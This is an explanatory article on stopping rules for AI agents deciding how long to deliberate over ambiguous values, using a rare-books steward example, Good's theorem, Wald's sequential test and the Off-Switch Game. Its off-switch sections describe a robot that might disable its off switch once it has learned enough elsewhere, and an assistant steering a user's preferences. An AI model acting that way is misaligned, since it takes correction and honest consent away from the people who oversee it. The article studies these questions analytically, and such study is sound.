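# When an AI should stop deliberating and commit to one interpretation of its values

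## Deferring, deliberating and committing

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, such as moving files, sending messages or spending money. People direct them in ordinary language, through instructions for a particular task or a general statement of values, and this language can often be read in more than one way. An agent that is unsure which reading is right can ask someone, look for evidence or think longer before it acts. All of this takes time, and some of it costs money, so at some point the agent has to stop and act on one reading. The question of when to stop belongs to both decision theory, the study of rational choice, and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

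### How readings come apart

The problem arises even with small instructions. "Clean up my Gmail", an example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a paper on whether language-model agents know when not to act, could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gave the case of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. More careful wording helps only partly, because prompts necessarily leave some details open, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out, and a model may fill them in from patterns in its training data. Broad statements of purpose have the same weakness. Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a formal specification may fit human intentions poorly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable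 and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, accordingly calls for models that understand people's intentions and values well enough to judge situations their instructions do not cover.

The gap usually does no harm, because the competing interpretations lead to the same action. *Inductive ambiguity* retells an old machine learning fable that shows how long a difference can stay hidden. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one. The network learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones. "Tanks" and "sunshine" fitted the training photographs equally well, and only a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day, or of a sunny forest without one, would have shown which the network had learned.

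The same article distinguishes between asking questions to refine one concept and asking which concept the user had in mind. A network that had already settled on brightness might show its user images of intermediate brightness and ask for labels, but the answers would only make it more exact about the wrong concept. Asking which concept the user meant is more useful, but an agent can do so only if it has noticed that there are several possibilities.

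A *value interpretation* is a reading of an agent's stated values or instructions that is precise enough to rank the agent's options. For example, "archive everything older than a year" is an interpretation of "clean up my Gmail", but "make the inbox tidier" is too vague to be one because it does not rank archiving against deleting.

If two interpretations differ over something the agent can reverse, it can try one and correct itself later. Many actions can't be reversed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when autonomous agents should abstain, lists deleted records, submitted forms, sent messages and completed payments, and adds that an early irreversible action in a multi-step task limits which corrections are possible later. The harm from a mistake then includes everything that follows from it. Agents also tend to proceed silently, leaving no record of which assumption they made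 or when a person could have stepped in.

*Commitment* means taking an action that is good under one interpretation and hard or impossible to undo if another is right. *Deliberation* is anything the agent does to learn which interpretation is right before acting on one, whether asking, observing or thinking. *Deferral* is holding back from a consequential action, or leaving it to a human, while the interpretation is unsettled. Deferral and deliberation usually go together, but an agent that hands the decision to its user and inquires no further defers without deliberating. Deferral can also be partial. For example, *AgentAbstain* counts an agent as abstaining if it completes the safe parts of a task and refuses the dangerous part.

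A *stopping rule* determines whether an agent should keep deliberating or commit, given what it has learned so far. Requiring the same level of confidence for every task would be a poor rule. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and computer-operating agents, argues that the choice between acting, observing and asking also depends on the resources another observation would use, how likely it is to resolve the ambiguity, whether the agent can reverse the action, and what happens if the decision is wrong. Slight doubt that is acceptable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible one.

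### The steward and the collection

Suppose a founder has left a library of rare books in the care of an AI steward, with the instruction to "preserve the collection". This could mean keeping the original objects intact (the object reading) or keeping their contents usable (the content reading). For years the difference has no consequences, because both readings require the steward to control the humidity, keep out insects and repair the roof.

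Then the paper starts to crumble. The steward can either cut the books out of their bindings and scan every page, which saves the text but destroys the books, or treat the volumes and seal them away, which saves the books but closes them to readers. The endowment can pay for only one of these programmes, so the steward cannot carry out the other later. The choice that matches the founder's intention is worth 100 and the other is worth 0.

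The founder is dead, but the trustees knew the founder, and the steward can ask them one at a time. Each trustee's answer matches the founder's intention with probability 0.7, whichever intention that was, and independently of the other answers. Each answer carries a loss of 2, on the same scale as the 100, for the trustee's time and the decay of the paper while the steward waits. The steward may ask any number of trustees, and initially considers the two readings equally likely.

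*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) contains a similar set-up. An agent on a grid considers two reward functions equally likely, one for a banker and one for a doctor. Collecting money is worth 10 under the first, and fetching a stethoscope is worth 1 under the second. The agent can learn which function is correct by walking to its father or its mother, but each turn reduces its reward by 0.1. One parent's answer is enough to identify the correct function. The steward's trustees are fallible, so it has to decide how many answers are enough.

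Bayes' rule gives the steward's degree of belief after each answer. The new odds on the content reading are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the answer if the content reading is right, divided by its probability if the object reading is right. Suppose the odds start at 1:1 and the first trustee favours the content reading, an answer with probability 0.7 if that reading is right and 0.3 if the object reading is right. The odds become 7:3, a probability of 0.70. A second answer for the content reading multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, to 49:9, a probability of 0.845. If a third trustee favours the object reading, the multiplier is 3/7 and the probability returns to 0.70.

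Since opposing answers cancel, the steward's belief depends only on the *lead*, the number of answers favouring one interpretation minus the number favouring the other. For a lead of *m*, the probability that the leading interpretation is right is

$$\frac{0.7^m}{0.7^m + 0.3^m}$$

| Lead | Odds for the leading interpretation | Probability that it is right | Probability that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
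| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.927 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 29.6 to 1 | 0.967 | 0.033 |

If the right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, the expected value of committing, before any deduction for the questions asked, is 100 times the probability in the third column. That is 50 at the start and 84.5 at a lead of 2.

The formula goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who applied it to juries. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compared a jury of 12 that convicts unanimously with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493 to convict. If all the jurors are equally reliable and vote independently, the narrow majority is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. For the steward, three answers to none and ten answers to seven both give 0.927, but the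 bill is 6 in the first case and 34 in the second.

List also shows that the result depends on the starting probability, which Condorcet's own formula fixes at one half, and on jurors being equally reliable whichever way the truth lies. A steward that began with a probability of only 0.2 for the content reading would reach 0.576, not 0.845, on a lead of 2 in its favour. Reliability would be unequal if, for example, trustees were right 80 per cent of the time when the founder cared about the objects and 60 per cent of the time when the founder cared about the contents. A lead of 3 for the content reading would then give 0.964 if the answers split three to none, and 0.998 if they split ten to seven. A divided board would be evidence for the content reading, because trustees err more often when that reading is true. The running example assumes equal reliability and even starting odds, so the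 lead summarises everything the steward has learned.

### Two ways to fail

A stopping rule can fail by never letting the agent commit. The steward that keeps asking loses 2 with each question and can't gain the 100 until it chooses. After 26 questions it has lost 52, so even if it then knew the founder's intention for certain, it would end with 48, less than it could expect from tossing a coin on the first day. This failure is easy to fall into because another answer can nearly always look worth having.

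The opposite failure is to commit to the wrong interpretation. A steward that acts on the first answer it hears will do so in 30 cases out of 100, while one that waits for a lead of 3 will do so in about 7. Such an error doesn't necessarily mean the rule is defective, because a sound rule that accepts some risk will sometimes lead to the wrong choice. The probability in the table rises with every step of the lead but never reaches 1, so a steward that insisted on certainty would never commit. The right threshold depends on how burdensome each question is and on the stakes.

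Machine-learning theory has a game with the same two failures. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk published by the AI alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this game, which is called "Knows What It Knows" learning. In each round the learner sees a new example and has to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a person would label a picture a cat. If it gives a number that is off by more than a set tolerance, it loses the whole game. It can instead declare the example ambiguous and see one label, which is partly random. The learner aims never to lose and not to declare ambiguity too often. It can do this by keeping every hypothesis that has predicted well so far and declaring ambiguity only when those hypotheses disagree by more than the tolerance. With a small, finite set of hypotheses, it wins with high probability.

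Developers' guidance to deployed models warns against both deliberating too long and committing too soon, but it sets no threshold for either and leaves the model to use its judgment. In the published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The document lists asking more clarifying questions than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. It also warns against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request.

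### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic works because the example turns a question about values into a question of fact, and without such a fact the 0.7 would have nothing to refer to. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) distinguish uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about one's own values, and note that decision theory has studied the first at length but the second very little. The steward's problem looks like the second kind, but the founder meant either the objects or the contents, and the trustees' answers are evidence about which.

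The example also assumes that the right interpretation is one of the two on the steward's list. "Knows What It Knows" learning needs the same assumption, and the MIRI talk counts this among the method's main problems, because the real world is larger than any hypothesis the learner can hold. If the founder had wanted above all to keep the library open to local schoolchildren, the steward would not learn this from more answers to the question "objects or contents?"

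The running example also fixes the steward's options, whereas real deliberation can change them. London and Mohseni model reflection on values as splitting a coarse option into finer ones that the agent had not considered. In their illustration, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. A steward that thought longer about "scan the books" might find a way to photograph them without cutting the bindings, and the two readings would no longer conflict.

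The choice is harder if the founder valued both things and never ranked them. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the two options were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other, but for the student it does not. Wang holds that better information would not make such a choice easier. A minority of philosophers think the difficulty always comes from missing knowledge, so further inquiry could in principle help. Wang also argues that agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise these cases, because a single numerical score makes every pair of options either ranked or tied.

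The steward could make this mistake. Suppose the founder had no intention on the point and the trustees' answers were no better than coin tosses. The lead would still reach 4 in one direction or the other, after 16 answers on average, and the steward would then calculate a probability of 0.967 for an intention that never existed. Trustees who share a mistake could also mislead the steward, even if the founder did have an intention, which is why the example makes their answers independent.

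## Why another question looks worth asking

The *value of information* is how much an agent expects a decision to improve if it learns something first, ignoring the time and other resources spent learning it. The agent can calculate this by taking the value it expects from hearing an answer and then choosing, and subtracting the value it expects from choosing now.

If the steward of the rare books chooses a programme without asking a trustee, the expected value is 50. If it asks one trustee and follows the answer, it will choose the right programme with probability 0.7, which raises the expected value to 70. The first answer is therefore worth 20, ten times the loss of 2 from asking. This calculation already allows for answers that point to the wrong programme.

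### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Information is free, in Good's sense, if it changes only the agent's beliefs, and not its options or how much it values each outcome.

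The proof takes only a few lines, which Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out. Write *P(e)* for the probability of hearing answer *e*, and *EU(a|e)* for the expected utility of option *a* once the agent has heard it. An agent that chooses now has to pick one option to cover every answer it might have heard, so the best it can expect is

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a|e)$$

An agent that asks first can pick a different option after each answer, and can expect

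$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a|e)$$

The expected value of choosing after an answer can't be lower than that of choosing without asking, because the agent can still make its original choice after any answer and will switch only when another option looks better. The steward's figures show the difference.

| | Trustee favours the contents (probability 0.5) | Trustee favours the objects (probability 0.5) | Average |
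|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the books | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Seal the books away | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Better of the two | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Choosing now yields the better of the two averages, which is 50. Asking first yields the average of the better figures, which is 70.

Information can also be valuable to an agent that would otherwise do nothing. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse pays $1 if it wins and loses $2 otherwise, so neither bet is worth taking. But if one horse has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain and the other has the same chance in sunshine, a reliable weather forecast makes one of the bets worth 25 cents on average.

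The gain from asking is zero only when the same option is best whatever the answer. If the steward's lead were already 4, one more answer could move it only to 5 or 3, and the steward would carry out the same programme either way. But five more answers could all go against the leading interpretation and reverse the lead. This has a probability of about 0.8 per cent, and changing programmes would then raise the steward's expected value from 30 to 70, so five free answers are still worth about 0.3. A long enough run of contrary answers could reverse any lead, so if answers were free, another batch would always be worth having. If each answer instead reduced the value by 2, those five would reduce it by 10, which is more than they are worth.

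Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, rather than trying to say when inquiry should end. If a horse has one chance of winning given a little evidence and another given a lot, and both figures are correct, why should a gambler prefer the second? Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved the theorem independently in 1954. Good also applied the result to evidence an agent already holds, by treating a look at one's own records as one more observation, provided that it takes negligible time or other resources. Under that condition, an agent that rereads its instructions and files is in the same position as one that asks a trustee.

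### Asking before acting

In AI alignment, the same reasoning supports an argument that an AI unsure of human preferences has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Switching off is worth 0.

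*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. The gain of 8 comes entirely from avoiding the bookings she would turn down, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average value of −20.

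In a second version, Rob is more confident, and the range runs from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40. Alice will approve with probability 0.9, and the approved bookings are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. Asking is still better, but only by 0.5.

These figures don't count Alice's time. A *delay cost* is what an agent loses with each further question or unit of time before it commits. If waiting for Alice's reply had a delay cost of 1, Rob would still ask in the first version but would book without asking in the second.

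| Possible value of the hotel to Alice | Book at once | Ask first | Ask first, with a delay cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.5 |

If every value from −*L* to *H* is equally likely, the gain from asking is *L*²/(2(*L* + *H*)). Both versions have a range 100 wide, but the worst case in the first is four times as bad, so the gain is 16 times as large. As an agent grows more confident, the gain from asking can therefore shrink very quickly, long before the chance of a bad outcome reaches zero.

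Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that a robot facing a rational human never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They compare this to the theorem on the value of information. The proof assumes there is no penalty for getting her decision. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results fail without this assumption.

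The human's decision about whether to switch the robot off must also depend on what the action is worth to her. The robot would gain nothing by exposing itself to lightning that was as likely to switch it off before a good action as before a bad one. If a rational human switches it off, that is evidence that the action would have been a mistake.

Designers could keep an AI asking by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this works partly by making the AI worse at its job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preferences. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

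The game has one round and one question, so it gives the robot a reason to ask once but doesn't show how many times to ask. The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. If a robot had already learned everything people could tell it, the need for information would give it no reason to defer to them. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

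### Thinking about the options themselves

Alice already knows the answer to Rob's question. An agent can also deliberate alone, by thinking harder about what its values imply for its options. London and Mohseni extend Good's theorem to this kind of thinking, which they call refinement.

For example, an agent can refine "scan the books" into two options, cutting the pages out or photographing the volumes whole. Formally, the agent takes an act *A* and a distinction it had overlooked, *B*₁ or *B*₂, and replaces *A* in its options with "*A* and *B*₁" and "*A* and *B*₂". The agent doesn't yet know the values, *u*₁ and *u*₂, that it will place on these versions once it has thought about them.

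Two assumptions connect the old valuation to the new ones. The first is a reflection principle: the agent's present valuation of an act must equal the valuation it expects to reach after thinking about it. If *q* is the probability that an agent doing *A* would end up doing the first version, the principle requires

$$U_0(A) = E[\,q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\,]$$

The agent may well expect to change its mind about *A*, but it can't expect the change to go in a particular direction. If it expects further thought to make scanning look better, it should value scanning more highly now.

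London and Mohseni call the second assumption refinement uncertainty. The agent's expectations about *u*₁ and *u*₂ must be spread continuously over a range of values, so the probability that the two versions turn out exactly equal is zero. This excludes an agent that already knows a distinction won't matter.

Under these assumptions their Theorem 11 states that refining one of the agent's best current options raises its expected utility. Let *V*₀ be the value of that option before refinement and *V*₀′ the value of the best alternative to it. After refinement the agent can choose the alternative or either of the new versions, so

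$$E[\max(V_0', u_1, u_2)] \;\geq\; E[\max(u_1, u_2)] \;>\; E[\,q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\,] = V_0$$

The result depends on the strict inequality in the middle, which holds because a weighted average of two different numbers is always less than the larger one. An agent that picks the coarse act gets the average, because it leaves open which version it will carry out, whereas an agent that has seen both versions can take the better one.

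Suppose the steward values scanning at 50 and could equally well end up using either method. It expects the value of each method to fall between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely and the two independent. Each method's average is still 50, as the reflection principle requires, but the better of the two is worth 53.3 on average. The gain of 3.3 is half the expected gap between them. If the values could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the better method would be worth 66.7 on average. Greater uncertainty about the details makes thinking more attractive, even though each method's average stays the same.

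The gain holds only on average. In a quarter of cases, the steward would learn that both methods are worth less than 50, making scanning a poorer option than it had thought. Sealing the books, still worth 50, would then be the better choice. Including that fallback raises the expected value in the narrower example from 53.3 to 54.2.

Corollary 12 applies the theorem repeatedly. If each refinement in a series meets the two assumptions, expected utility rises at every step:

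$$E[V_0] < E[V_1] < \cdots < E[V_k]$$

This sequence gives the agent no reason to stop. In London and Mohseni's mathematical framework, any description can be divided into more detailed ones, so the agent never runs out of distinctions to consider. Under Good's theorem, an answer can be worth nothing when it can't affect the choice. Under Theorem 11, however, every refinement has strictly positive value, though later ones may add very little. Both the theorem and the corollary assume that thinking has no cost, but London and Mohseni give a separate theorem for refinements with a fixed cost.

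The assumptions are stronger than they look. Refinement uncertainty has to hold at every step, and an agent could reasonably lose it. For example, a steward that had already chosen the camera, the lighting and the order of the shelves might be sure that any remaining distinction was trivial. London and Mohseni also acknowledge that an agent can control its actions only up to some level of precision, beyond which finer descriptions give it no new options. The comparison with the average can also overstate the benefit of early reflection. If the steward would have noticed the gentler method anyway when the work began, thinking of it beforehand would gain little.

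An agent whose values conflict has another reason to keep deliberating. London and Mohseni show that refining an act sometimes reveals a version that is best on both of two competing values, so the agent no longer has to decide how much weight each deserves. They prove that the probability of this is greater than zero when the agent's expectations allow for such a version. The agent can therefore always hope that a little more thought will make a hard choice unnecessary, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is.

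### When free information looks harmful

Each of Good's assumptions can fail, and an agent may then have reason to refuse an answer even if it is free.

Sometimes information changes the value of the options. Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could first read a summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so the reader prefers to choose without it. Questions about values could have a similar effect. As Neth notes, Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, which can count against asking. Rob might even have an incentive to steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, which would be a bad reason to ask.

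An agent might also follow a different decision rule, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory, which allows it to give extra weight to its worst outcomes. Suppose the agent could not seal the books, and the alternative to scanning were ordinary storage, worth 40 under either reading. An expected-utility maximiser would value scanning at 50 and asking one trustee first at 55, because it could scan after a favourable answer and use storage after an unfavourable one.

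Now suppose the steward discounts its chances of doing better than the worst outcome by squaring their probabilities. Scanning is then worth only 25, so without asking it would choose storage, which is worth 40. If it asked, it would scan if the answer were favourable, and there is a 15 per cent chance that the answer would be favourable but wrong. Under the same weighting, asking first is worth 36.25, less than the certain 40 from storage. A risk-averse steward of this kind would refuse the free answer because it might be misleading, and would choose storage at once.

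Imprecise beliefs can have a similar effect. An agent with too little evidence for a single probability may use a range instead. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to such agents under the plausible existing decision rules. Suppose the steward knew only that a trustee's reliability was between 0.1 and 0.9. Before the trustee spoke, the probability of the content reading would be 0.5. After either answer, it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A steward that judged each option by the lowest expected value in its range would scan now, with an expected value of 50, but after hearing the trustee it would choose storage, with an expected value of 40. Foreseeing this, it would prefer to scan at even odds without hearing the answer. The result depends on how such an agent plans a sequence of choices, which Bradley and Steele say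 may be controversial.

Even an agent that maximises expected utility with precise probabilities may doubt its own reasoning. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and Neth argues that few agents should be certain of this. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. Seeing the first toss would make a modest bet worth one third of a dollar. But she fears she might read too much into it and take a much riskier bet, with an expected loss of $2. She does better not to look at the first toss if she puts the probability of this mistake above one in seven.

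Neth also proves two general results, assuming that an agent's errors in updating are unrelated to which option is best. First, an agent's doubts about whether it will update correctly never increase the value of information. Second, if an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, there is some possible choice for which it should refuse free information.

The steward's first question is worth asking even with a lot of self-doubt. If the steward might read the answer backwards with probability ε, asking is worth 70 − 40ε, which is more than the 50 from not asking as long as ε is below one half. Self-doubt weakens the case for later questions more. At a lead of 2, the next answer can't improve the choice, but overreacting to it could make the choice worse. If ε is now the probability that the steward abandons the leading interpretation after a single contrary answer, the next answer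 is worth about −14.5ε. This kind of doubt gives an agent a reason to stop asking and keep its current view.

Approval can be unreliable. In the hotel example, Alice might be lying, deceiving herself, or misheard. Neth supposes that her reply fails to match her real preference with probability ε. If Rob is confident, asking and then doing as she says is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so he should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If he is less confident, it is worth 18 − 26ε, and he should keep asking until ε reaches about 31 per cent.

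This does not contradict Good's theorem, because when Rob defers to Alice, it gives up the option of booking after she says no. The theorem implies that if Rob could listen to her and then decide for itself, her reply could never lower its expected utility. But with an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would then book even after a refusal, because it would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8.

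Neth considers this a serious weakness of the Off-Switch Game as a safety argument. The game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. But if approval can mislead, an AI's willingness to defer depends on its initial probabilities about those preferences, and these probabilities may be just as hard to specify. An AI with strange initial probabilities could calculate correctly and still go ahead with an irreversible plan.

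Unreliable humans don't always make an AI more eager to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

$$\sigma^2 E[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ measures how steeply her probability of approval rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. When the gain is negative, the robot acts at once if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has good reason not to offer the child an off switch. A robot may also drop a proposal that looks bad on average without asking, even though the human would have wanted it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumptions of a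 bell curve and a particular model of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Some apparent mistakes come from how a question is asked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person forced to choose between options she can't rank may choose differently on different days, and so look irrational to the AI. If the AI treats this inconsistency as ordinary error, it will have less reason to defer to her. But her answers may mean that she has no settled preference, and the AI would do better to let her say so.

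Finally, the human may not know something the AI knows. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. The assistant knows whether the code was written for the old or the new version of the operating system, and the user knows which version is installed. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, but new code crashes a computer running the old one. The expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks and the user decides as well as she can, but 1.75 if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. In other examples, giving the human more information makes the AI defer less often.

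## Weighing another question against the cost of delay

The steward of the rare books loses 2 in value for every answer, so Good's theorem, which concerns free information, no longer settles whether to ask. The steward has an *optimal stopping* problem. At each point it can stop and take the value of its best option, or give up 2 to continue and then choose again.

The value of paying for an answer depends on what the steward would do after hearing it, and that may include asking again. A recursion, which defines a quantity partly in terms of itself, can express this. Let *V*(*m*) be the expected value, from now on, of having a lead of *m* and making every later choice as well as possible. Let *p*ₘ be the probability that the leading interpretation is right, and *u*ₘ the probability that the next trustee will favour it. Then

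$$V(m) = \max\{\,100\,p_m,\;\; -2 + u_m V(m+1) + (1-u_m)V(m-1)\,\}$$

The first term is the value of committing now. The second is the value of spending 2 and having the lead rise or fall by one. Since trustees are right with probability 0.7, *u*ₘ = 0.7*p*ₘ + 0.3(1 − *p*ₘ). At a tie, either answer produces a lead of 1, so the second term is −2 + *V*(1). The formula leaves out what the steward has already spent, because no later choice can recover it.

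### The best lead for the steward

Since the steward's belief depends only on the lead, and getting each further answer involves the same loss as the last, the best rule is to commit when the lead reaches some fixed number.

This requires the average number of questions under each rule. Each answer increases the right interpretation's lead by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A steward that stops at a lead of *m* finishes with the right interpretation *m* ahead with probability *p*ₘ, and otherwise with the wrong one *m* ahead, so the right interpretation's final lead averages *m*(2*p*ₘ − 1). Dividing this by 0.4 gives the average number of questions.

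| Commit at a lead of | Probability of the right choice | Questions on average | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 79.9 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 9.3 | 18.7 | 78.0 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 12.1 | 24.3 | 74.3 |

The recursion confirms that the steward does best by stopping at a lead of 3. At a lead of 2, asking again is worth more than committing (86.8 against 84.5), but at a lead of 3, committing is worth more (92.7 against 91.5). Stopping one step too early or too late loses only about 2, but stopping at a lead of 1 loses 11.9.

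If each answer had a cost of 0.2 instead of 2, the best lead to stop at would be 6, reached after about 15 questions. At a cost of 0.02, it would be 9, reached after about 22. Only the ratio of the cost to the prize matters, so making the prize ten times larger has the same effect as dividing the cost by ten. Either change adds about three to the best lead. Making the stakes ten times higher therefore justifies more deliberation, but far less than ten times as much.

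### Wald's sequential test

The steward's rule is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes how to collect cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses. After each observation, the investigator divides the probability of all the evidence so far under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. The investigator keeps sampling while this ratio stays between two limits and stops when the ratio passes either one.

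In Wald's version, the investigator chooses the acceptable risk of each kind of error, and those risks determine the limits. If both risks are 5 per cent, the limits are roughly 19 and 1/19. A steward using these limits would stop at a lead of 4, where its odds first pass the upper limit. The recursion instead uses the prize and the cost of a question to calculate how much risk is worth accepting. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick solved that version in 1949, according to *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015).

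Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. If the steward instead had to fix the number of trustees in advance and follow the majority, it would need 13 trustees to match the accuracy of the lead-of-3 rule. That would cost 26, while the lead-of-3 rule costs 12.8 on average. The best panel of fixed size has five trustees and a net value of 73.7, which is 6.2 less than the steward can get by deciding after each answer whether to hear another.

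### Looking only one question ahead

Solving a recursion is hard when an agent has many options and many possible questions. A common shortcut is a *one-step rule*, under which the agent stops asking when the delay from the next question would outweigh the value of that question alone.

The steward's first answer is worth 20, so under the one-step rule it asks. Once one programme has a lead of 1, the next answer can only raise the lead to 2 or produce a tie. Neither result gives the steward a reason to switch programmes, so the next answer alone is worth nothing. Under the one-step rule the steward therefore commits, with a net value of 68.0 rather than 79.9.

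Two more answers, however, are worth 8.4. There is a 0.21 probability that both will go against the leading interpretation, in which case the steward will change programmes, raising its expected value from 30 to 70. Since two answers cost 4, they are well worth getting, although the first would be worthless without the second.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, found the same weakness in programs that decide how many simulations to run before choosing an action, such as a move in Go. They call the one-step rule "myopic" and observe that it tends to stop too early, because changing the choice of action often takes more than one computation. They also prove that the one-step rule never continues when the best rule would stop.

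An agent can't dismiss a question just because no answer to it would change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that consulting a source that can't change the decision never lowers the expected value of consulting another source afterwards, and can raise it. In one of their examples, an agent is considering three possible states of the world. Consulting a source that can't change its choice raises the value of a second source by a quarter, because the first often makes one state unlikely and the second is good at telling the other two apart.

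They also prove that one source can reduce the value of another only if it might change the decision. The steward's trustees illustrate both results. Two trustees are substitutes at a tie, because any one trustee's answer is worth 20 but the next is then worth nothing by itself. The same two are complements at a lead of 1, where a single answer is worth nothing but has a 42 per cent chance of producing a tie, which would make the following answer worth 20. Together their answers are therefore worth 0.42 × 20, which gives the same 8.4 as before.

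Looking further ahead helps an agent choose when to stop. Under a *look-ahead* rule, the agent considers plans with up to *k* more questions and continues if any of them is better than stopping. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* discusses these rules in general form. With *k* = 1 the steward stops at a lead of 1, with *k* = 2 at a lead of 2, and with *k* = 3 at a lead of 3, which is the best lead.

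The last of these is a very close call. At a lead of 2, the steward would change programmes only if the next three answers all went against the leading interpretation, and this possibility is worth 3.04. Asking all three questions as a batch would cost 6. But a steward that stops as soon as the lead reaches 3, or returns to 2, will ask only 1.5 questions on average, at a cost of 3.03. Continuing is worthwhile only because the steward can stop partway, so an agent that compared fixed batches of questions would have stopped at a lead of 2.

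### Why a little information can be worthless

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave a general account of this problem in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that a small amount of information has a marginal value of zero in this model. Unless the information is useless, its value must therefore rise at an increasing rate over some range.

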